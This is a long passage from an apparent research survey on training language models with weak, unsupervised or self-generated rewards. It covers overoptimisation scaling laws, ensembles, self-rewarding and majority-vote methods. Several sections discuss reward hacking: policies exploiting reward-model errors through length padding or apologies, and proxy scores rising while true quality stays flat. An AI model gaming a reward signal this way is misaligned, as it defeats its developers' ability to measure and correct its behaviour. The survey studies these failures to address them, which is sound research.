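The small model agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs, yet policies trained on its labels scored slightly higher than policies trained on human labels. The scores came from a large separate reward model that stood in for true quality. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters scored 4.84 with the small model's labels and 4.63 with human labels, and one with 13 billion scored 6.91 and 6.69. The same held for summaries of Reddit posts. When GPT-4 compared the replies instead, the two sets of policies did about equally well. Using a bigger labeller hardly helped. The smallest policy scored 4.91 with labels from an 8-billion-parameter model and 4.52 with labels from GPT-4, which had no training on the task.

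Tao and Li examined the pairs on which the small model and the people disagreed. In one, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The human labeller preferred a reply that asked whether the user meant nutrients, while the small model preferred one that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. Across all the disagreements, the separate reward model agreed with the small model 44.3% of the time. By that measure, the human labels were more accurate by 4 or 5 points over the whole dataset. They still did not produce better policies, probably because the small model erred mostly on pairs that were close in quality, where a wrong label does little harm.

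A policy trained *only* on pairs where the small model's labels contradicted people's still improved by 1.79 points over the untrained model, compared with 2.61 points for a policy trained on all the pairs. Much of the 1.79 points may have nothing to do with which reply the labels favoured. Before the preference training, each policy also learned to imitate the replies its labeller had chosen, and imitating any sensible chat reply helps a model that has never seen a chat.

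The study is good evidence that human labels on ordinary chat contain a lot of random error, and that a small model can smooth it out. It doesn't show what would happen with systematic error. People can judge chat replies and short summaries reasonably well. The small model learned from human labels, so if most labellers had made the same mistake, its own labels would have repeated it. Detecting that mistake would require a measure of quality that didn't share it, but the study used a reward model and GPT-4, both as substitutes for human opinion.

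Tao and Li say that their findings challenge the gap that Burns and colleagues reported for reward modelling, and that accuracy on human preferences is a poor test because those preferences are too unreliable. But purely random errors in the test labels can't account for that gap, because they pull every model's measured accuracy towards 50% in the same proportion and so leave the share of the gap recovered unchanged. A reward model can misrank many close pairs and still be good enough to train a chat model, which makes the two studies easier to reconcile.

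### A reward model without human labels

If shared human mistakes are the danger, a developer could leave human labels out altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with a pretrained model's own sense of which labels belong together. (Jiaxin Wen, the first author, also led the 2024 experiments in which trained models misled human evaluators.) Their method, internal coherence maximisation, takes a set $D$ of unlabelled claims, such as "response A is more helpful than response B", and searches for the assignment of true and false that maximises

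$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how confidently the pretrained model $P_\theta$ can infer each label $y_i$ from all the other claims and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can end up giving every claim the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

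Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with two claims and their reverses: that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. Labeling both claims true fits a single concept the model has learned, harmlessness, so each label helps it predict the other. The model has learned no concept that would make only one of them true.

There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so the search begins with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if $U$ rises. Early on it also keeps some changes that lower $U$, so that it doesn't get stuck.

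On two benchmarks with known answers, models fine-tuned on these labels scored almost as well as models fine-tuned on the correct ones, with 77.0% against 78.1% at checking school mathematics and 90.9% against 92.0% at spotting common misconceptions. On Alpaca, a set of paired chat replies, models trained on the method's labels scored 68.0%, and those trained on human labels scored 65.5%. One person labeled each Alpaca training pair, while the test labels were the majority view of four people, so random error in the human training labels probably explains part of the gap. Labels from GPT-4o did no better than the human ones, at 65.2%. Wen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the human data used to train chat models limits their judgment of helpfulness, which would mean the inheritance premise holds in this case.

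"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" tested models and people on pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, asking which author was the man. Five annotators were right 60% of the time. The paper's method, which uses no human labels, reached 80%, the same as training with true labels, while prompting the model with human labels did much worse. This shows that a pretrained model can have an ability that people lack, and that a developer can draw it out without knowing the answers. The result is weaker evidence against learning from people, because the prompt contained human labels for only 48 examples, and those labels were 53.8% accurate. Nobody tested what a model would learn from many thousands of labels at 60% accuracy. If the errors in those labels were random, the model could do far better than 60%.

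Wen and colleagues then built a full reward model. They had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and fine-tuned it on those labels. They trained a second reward model on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, a larger model, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality.

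An earlier version of the paper, which used smaller models, made a stronger claim. Wen and colleagues reported that the reward model trained without human labels beat its human-supervised counterpart on RewardBench, by 75.0% to 72.2%, and that its assistant won 60% of direct comparisons. The later result, a draw on average with a stronger model, is safer to rely on. Both versions used another reward model to evaluate the assistants, so the experiments show only that the assistants scored well on Anthropic's own reward model.

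The method can find only concepts that are salient to the pretrained model, meaning ones that the model readily uses to sort the examples. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the original method also fails on long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once. The experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet used a version modified to avoid this problem.

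### Failed replications and harder tests

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that they could not reproduce the coherence method's results with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the method had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were correct, and other researchers told Shrivastava and Qi's group about similar problems. Stopping at the peak would not be a fair fix, because finding the peak requires correct labels.

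Much simpler techniques came close to the published results. Showing the model a single Alpaca example with a *random* label brought it within one point of what it achieved with several correctly labelled examples. Fine-tuning the model on its own labels, after removing contradictions, worked nearly as well as using correct labels on both Alpaca and school mathematics. On the blog posts, the model scored about 75% with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original paper. The group thinks a stray space at the end of the original prompts may have hurt performance. These results make the coherence objective look less important, and they seem to strengthen the broader finding that pretrained models can already do these tasks and need little help to use that ability.

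The benefit of self-generated labels also stops growing as the training set gets larger. Shrivastava and colleagues found that these labels kept up with correct ones at roughly 2,000 training examples, but not at around 30,000. At the larger size, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points, while self-generated labels raised it by less or not at all, and in some runs accuracy collapsed to near chance. The researchers suggest that large training runs teach a model something new as well as bringing out what it already knows, and a reward signal made only from the model's existing knowledge can't teach it anything new.

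*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that helps explain when coherent labels should be correct. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which patterns of behaviour are plausible. Preferring coherent labels then discourages complicated rules that happen to fit a few examples. The paper's guarantee depends on how closely the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data. A misconception repeated consistently in human writing can also be coherent, and the model may assign it a higher probability than the truth.

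Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to expose this kind of failure. They tested several methods that read a verdict from the model's internal activity. They also tested a relative of the coherence method, though not the method itself, that needs less compute and has similar accuracy. In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. In another test, the methods had to label claims by politicians and commentators as true or false. Nearly all of them produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their truth.

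Most methods also became poor at ranking safe computer commands above malicious ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. The best exception had learned from correct labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, but it worked well only with the larger of two models. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Averaging many methods, or combining self-generated labels with correct labels from easy tasks, helped in some tests but not reliably.

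The datasets are artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that some are unrealistic. But they show how the shared human mistake in the worked example could return even after a developer has removed every human label. A reward model can learn the mistake from labellers or from its pretraining text. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

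An external reward model can be trained without human labels, though the argument for self-reward tends to conflate the two. Wen and colleagues built an external reward model using training pairs that no person had labelled. In the earlier version, it came from an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and scored a policy based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Someone convinced that human labels will fail therefore has a reason to drop the labels, but not yet a reason to have the policy score itself.

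People still chose what the reward model should look for. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep doing this by writing the principles and checking that the model interprets them as intended. On tasks where people can't tell which answer is better, they would have to check this with a model's help or on easier examples.

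## Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy as the policy improves

Even a reward model trained on good labels can become inaccurate, because it stays the same while the policy changes. This is the argument's third premise, and it applies most strongly to off-the-shelf reward models, which were trained on other models' answers.

### What an off-the-shelf reward model contains

An off-the-shelf reward model reflects how particular judges rated particular answers. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan et al., 2025) uses four public datasets with different kinds of judges and answers. In HH-RLHF, people chose between language models' replies. In a dataset from the programming site Stack Overflow, people voted on answers written by other people. A third dataset contains 179,000 comparisons of summaries, some written by people and some by machines. In UltraFeedback, models such as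 LLaMA wrote 256,000 responses to 64,000 instructions and GPT-4 scored them, so the dataset contains no human verdicts.

A reward model trained on UltraFeedback learns from GPT-4's ratings of answers by LLaMA and other models from the same period. If a developer uses it to train a much stronger policy, the reward model will often have to compare two answers that are both better than almost anything in its training data.

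### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is the difference between the answers a reward model learned from and those it now has to score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length as an example. If the longer answers in the training data are always better, the reward model learns to give extra points for length, which is correct for those answers. The policy then trains against these scores and writes longer answers. Some of the added length is useful at first, but eventually it becomes padding. The reward model keeps adding points because its training pairs included no answer that lost for being too long.

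The reward model would still do as well on its original test pairs as it did at release. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that accurate predictions on the original answers don't guarantee good behaviour on the optimised policy's answers. Many features besides length can cause trouble. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

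Training a policy against a reward model's scores is one cause of distribution shift. The shift can also exist before training begins, if a developer pairs an old reward model with a new policy that already writes differently from the models available when the reward model was trained.

### How training selects the reward model's mistakes

Overoptimisation means training against a reward model past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. Think of each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Among many answers, the one with the top score is probably good, but it probably also has an error in its favour. Gao and colleagues work out the size of this effect for the case where quality $q$ and error $e$ are independent and normally distributed. If both average zero, an answer with score $s$ has expected quality

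$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The reward model overestimates the improvement, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Random error of this kind can waste half of the training effort without making the policy worse.

True quality falls only if the errors behave differently, for instance by growing as answers move away from the training data. Gao and colleagues think this is mostly what happened in their experiments. Under this distribution shift, the reward model scores some answers much too high, and training then makes the policy more likely to write them.

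### The formulas of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They then optimised a language model's outputs against the smaller models and tracked the outputs' gold scores.

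They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one, with no further training. The alternative was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the starting policy by

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

The true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

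$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ describes how quickly optimisation increases the true reward at first, and $b$ describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that gain later. Both constants depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

Take best-of-$n$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$. The slope of the curve is $1 - 0.4d$, so true reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and is back to zero at $d = 5$. For best-of-$n$ the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which converts these distances into numbers of answers:

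| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| About 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

With these constants, choosing among 16 answers achieves about four-fifths of the maximum possible gain, and losing the entire gain would take more answers than anyone will ever generate. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

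Reinforcement learning is more dangerous in this respect. Each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the formula for reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. (The formula fails very close to $d = 0$, where it implies an infinite slope.) Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain.

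Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More labels helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

The curves measure only the gap between a reward model and its labeller. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiment omits a second gap, between what labellers choose and what people actually want. This second gap is probably the larger problem when humans can no longer judge a model's work, and a curve that peaks late by the labeller's standard may peak much earlier when measured against what people want.

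Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model, when a policy with an implicit reward is trained on a fixed set of preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

### Newer reward models

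The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, which are very weak by today's standards. The best recent update is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026. It uses newer reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a gold model with 70 billion, and asks how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In its mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

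$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between answers, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$, moving the policy further can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation.

The limit rises slowly with more data. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. In the experiments, the best achievable gain grew at about the predicted rate for all three sizes of reward model. However, the gold model supplied every label, and the researchers reweighted or selected existing answers without training a policy.

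In *Better Call Reward* (October 2026), a study of legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls during training, while the true reward stayed close to zero. The answers grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the length limit. This result is worse than the 2022 curves because training had no useful early phase.

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but this doesn't reliably help either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which these models consistently did better on validation tasks than versions that answered immediately. The advantage shrank, and often reversed, when a policy was trained against them. A developer who picks an off-the-shelf reward model from a leaderboard may therefore pick the wrong one.

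### Retraining on fresh answers

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a refitted reward model in each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, every round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total is

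$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

Retraining over $k$ rounds adds $b\,d \log k$. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with a small, 410-million-parameter policy. In every round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Keeping all the old labels with the new ones worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

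Wolf and colleagues also found that policies did best when each round started from the original model. A policy that continued from the previous round couldn't recover after overoptimising twice, even with a newly fitted reward model. This is a problem for a self-improvement pipeline, which normally builds each round on the last.

In the superalignment regime, retraining the reward model fails because people can no longer rank the policy's newest answers correctly. This problem did not arise in these experiments, because the gold model's judgments were correct by definition. Retraining on human labels would adapt the reward model to the policy's current style, but would also train it to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

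*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states during training, so that its scores can adapt as the policy changes. This may make it harder for the policy to keep exploiting the same loopholes. But although the internal states reflect how the policy has changed, they don't show which of its answers are better.

### Ensembles

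A developer can also train several reward models on the same human labels, without collecting new ones, and combine their scores by taking the average or the lowest. A bad answer then gets a high score only if most or all of the models overrate it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation, especially when the models start from separately pretrained networks. But some failures remained because every model in the ensemble made similar errors.

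Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain how much shared errors matter. If each of $J$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the error in their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

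Disagreement within the ensemble won't reveal a shared error, because reward models that make the same mistake agree, just as human labellers do. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect such an error, because an answer that really was that good would get the same scores. Distinguishing a shared error from a good answer requires outside evidence of quality or a further assumption about the errors. They suggest combining sources that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

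Ensembles can therefore still help in the superalignment regime, but mainly with errors that differ between reward models. Reward models trained on the same human labels will share whatever mistakes most of the labellers made.

### Limits on how far the policy may move

The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF needs no new labels, so it can also be used when humans can no longer judge the model's work. In their experiments, however, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a given distance from the starting policy, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

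The best time to stop training is when true reward peaks, but a developer can't identify that point from the reward model's score, which usually keeps rising past it. A cautious developer can stop early and accept a smaller gain. But stopping early prevents good changes as well as bad ones, which is a serious drawback in a pipeline meant to keep improving.

### A separate reward model that labels its own data

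Huang, Fan and colleagues' Self-Evolved Reward Learning shows that a separate reward model doesn't have to stay frozen when the human labels run out. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains a reward model on 15% of a dataset's preference labels.
2. This model estimates, for every answer in the unlabelled pairs, the probability that the answer is good.
3. At first, the method keeps pairs where one answer's probability is above 0.55 and the other's is below 0.45. Later it moves on to pairs of more similar quality, and keeps those whose probabilities differ by more than 0.3.
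4. The reward model trains on its own verdicts about these pairs, and the process repeats until too few pairs qualify.
5. The finished reward model scores a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning.

For Llama 3 8B, one of the models tested, accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | 15% of labels | After self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
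| Summaries | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Stack Overflow | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

Across three models and four datasets, self-labelling added 7.9 points on average and ended within 0.3 points of training on all the labels. On HH-RLHF, the researchers estimate that it cuts the cost per example from 67 cents to 10. Replacing the initial human labels with GPT-4o's lowered accuracy by only about one more point.

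These savings are impressive, but the method hasn't yet been tested against distribution shift. The reward model relabels answer pairs already in the dataset and is fixed again before the policy starts training. Huang, Fan and colleagues leave to future work the full loop, in which the improved policy writes new answers for the reward model to label.

The mathematical argument for why the method improves also assumes that the first reward model is right more than half the time, both overall and when it is confident. If most labellers share a mistake, this assumption fails on the affected questions. The reward model would then confidently mislabel new pairs and train on those labels.

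Updating a separate reward model on its own verdicts means it is no longer fixed, but adds no outside evidence about which answers are better. Self-reward has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues warn that when policies and evaluators develop together, they may adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stagnates or declines.

### How long a fixed reward model stays useful

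Training against a fixed, imperfect reward model usually starts to do harm if it continues long enough. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern: performance really improves at first, then often begins to fall. A developer could therefore use an external reward model for the first rounds and then replace it.

An off-the-shelf reward model may be useful for only a short part of training, or not at all. The reward models in the 2022 experiments had learned from the starting policy's own answers, so they were most accurate when training began. An off-the-shelf model lacks this advantage, so researchers have to measure how much it can still improve a particular policy, as they have done with popular reward models such as Starling, Skywork and InternLM2.

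A stronger policy also gains less from a fixed reward model. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters improved less against the same reward model than one with 1.2 billion. But the larger policy did not overoptimise more, and its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that a fixed reward model may become unhelpful to a better policy before it becomes especially harmful.

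The premise therefore supports replacing a fixed reward model at some point, rather than avoiding one altogether.

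## How a model supplies its own reward

If a fixed reward model stops helping and better labels aren't available, a developer can let the policy score its own answers. The policy can grade each answer in words, against a rubric. The developer can instead compute a score from the probabilities the policy assigns to its answers, or from how often those answers agree.

### Grading answers with a rubric

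Yuan and colleagues built a series of three models from Llama 2 70B, a Meta model that had only been pretrained.

1. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, all of which annotators had ranked best for their prompt, together with the 1,630 examples of judging. This produced the first model, $M_1$.
2. A different model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts after reading eight examples.
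3. $M_1$ wrote four answers to each new prompt.
4. $M_1$ graded every answer out of five. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
5. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.
6. DPO trained $M_1$ on 3,964 of these pairs, which produced $M_2$. The researchers then repeated steps 2 to 5 with $M_2$ as writer and judge, and trained it on 6,942 new pairs to get $M_3$.

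The grading prompt has the model score each answer out of five by adding points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth if it is well organised and reads like a reply from an AI assistant, and a fifth if it is expert and tailored to the question. The model justifies its grade in up to 100 words before giving the total.

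The wording of this prompt matters a great deal. Before the model had seen any judging examples, it agreed with people 65.1% of the time with this additive prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with a prompt that described five levels of quality and asked it to choose one. The 26.6% figure is far below chance, probably because equal scores counted as disagreement.

| | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
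| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Pairs of replies ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts with every reply ranked as people did | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Replies given full marks that people ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, $M_3$ beat $M_2$ on 47.7% of prompts and lost on 12.5%. But answers had more than doubled in length since $M_1$, and these win rates don't adjust for a judge's preference for long answers. Judging also improved less steadily than agreement on pairs suggests, since the other two measures of agreement stalled or fell in the last round.

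The model improved little at mathematics. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 out of 10 for $M_1$ to 4.17 for the final model, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues note that the Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning, and suggest that their training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

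### Judging the judgments

The self-rewarding loop trains the model only to write better answers, so any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* argues that this is why progress soon levels off, and adds training for judging. The same model writes answers as the actor, grades them as the judge, and decides as the meta-judge which of two judgments of the same answer is more accurate.

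The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. Each answer's score was the average of its valid judgments.

To stop answers from growing longer each round, the researchers changed how they chose the best and worst. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores for a prompt. The preferred answer is the *shortest* one that scores at least

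$$S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

and the rejected answer is the *longest* one that scores at most $S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the rule picks the shortest answer scoring 4.2 or more and the longest scoring 3.8 or less. Setting $\rho$ to 0 turns the rule off.

For each prompt, the judge's training data comes from the answer whose 11 scores vary most. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that answer two at a time. Because it tends to favour either the first or the second position, the researchers show it each pair in both orders and give less weight to wins from the favoured position. If judgments shown first win 70% of the time, a win from the first position counts as 0.3 and a win from the second counts as 0.7.

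From these weighted wins they calculate an Elo score for each judgment, as in chess ratings. If $B_{mn}$ is the weighted number of times that judgment $m$ beat judgment $n$, the Elo scores $\varepsilon$ are those that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with judgments in place of answers. The judgments with the highest and lowest Elo scores form a preference pair, which the researchers discard if the winning judgment is too long. They then use DPO to train the model on pairs of answers and pairs of judgments in the first two rounds, and on only pairs of answers in the last two.

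| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Self-rewarding with the length rule | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| After the judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.9%, so about 2.6 of the 16.5 points gained came from training on the human-checked judging examples, before any self-training. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout. In a one-round trial, using an external reward model to score answers gave worse results than having the model judge its own.

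The table's comparison with self-rewarding is imperfect because the two runs used different settings for the length rule. The self-rewarding run used $\rho = 0$ for three rounds and 0.1 for the fourth, while the Meta-Rewarding run used 0.32 in rounds 2 and 3 and 0.4 in round 4. The difference in settings probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because self-rewarding reached only 35.8% when the researchers raised $\rho$ to 0.3 in its fourth round. But most of the gap appeared in round 4, two rounds after judge training had stopped. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

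The judge did not keep improving either. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2% before self-training to 66.6% after the second round, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth, while the win rate kept rising. The researchers suspect distribution shift, because the judge trained on the model's own answers but was tested on answers written by people. They also found that the meta-judge's biases grew during training.

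### Implicit rewards and prompts for worse answers

A model that has trained with DPO can score answers without writing any judgments. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, call their method DICE. It scores an answer by its implicit reward minus a penalty for length:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

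Here $\pi_{t-1}$ is the current policy, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the policy one round earlier, and $|y|$ is the answer's length. In the first round, $\pi_{t-2}$ is the model before the original DPO training.

The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and DPO trains on the best and worst of them according to the formula. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ so that preferred and rejected answers have about the same average length. Without the penalty, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They also mixed in some of the original preference data to keep the policy from forgetting its earlier training. In the best run with the Zephyr model, this data made up half of the training pairs.

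The formula rewards an answer for having become more likely in the previous round, so training continues in the same direction. GPT-4's judgments in UltraFeedback set that direction in the first round, though Chen and colleagues call them human preference data. The policy's first "self-reward" is therefore an approximation of GPT-4's preferences.

After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr-7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. When the same models graded their own answers with a written prompt, they reached only 14.1% and 21.8%. Much of the gain came from the length penalty. In a first round using only Zephyr's own answers, the win rate reached 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement beyond three rounds.

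A small model may also judge too poorly for a grading rubric to work. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B to grade its own answers, and it gave more than 80% of them a 4 out of 5. They therefore dropped judging and instead asked the model to write one answer that deserves 10 out of 10 and another that deserves less, treating the first as preferred. The lower mark rises from 3 in the first round to 5 in the second and 9 in the third, so the pairs become harder to tell apart. The method reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.5%.

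This loop never scores an answer, but it still relies on the model's judgement of quality. The proof that the answers differ in quality assumes that the model's implicit scores centre on an answer's true quality. If the model is wrong about what makes an answer good, asking for a 10 will produce the wrong kind of answer.

### Rewards from agreement

When a question has one short answer, the policy can answer it many times and take a vote. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, treats the most common answer as if it were correct. If $y_i$ is the final answer in attempt $i$ and $\hat{y}$ is the most common one, the reward is

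$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = \hat{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The five attempts that ended in 12 get a reward of 1, whatever reasoning led to it. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of the group. In GRPO, a widely used one, Yang and colleagues give the size of the push as

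$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Attempts that ended in 12 get +0.77 and the others get −1.29, so training makes 12 more likely. If all eight attempts had given the same answer, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the problem. A model trained by voting therefore learns most from problems that it answers somewhat inconsistently.

*TTRL* reports that a model can end up more accurate than the majority votes that supplied its labels, and nearly as accurate as one trained on the correct answers. This is possible because the labels change as the model trains. Training on problems where the majority is right may improve the model's reasoning on other problems, and so change later votes.

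The vote can also be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes. The first is chance, since a wrong answer can win when the model makes only a few attempts, and more attempts fix this. The second is that the model may favour a wrong answer. If it gives the right answer 25% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. The researchers note that nobody can generally detect the second problem without outside supervision, so their method addresses the first by changing the model less when the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

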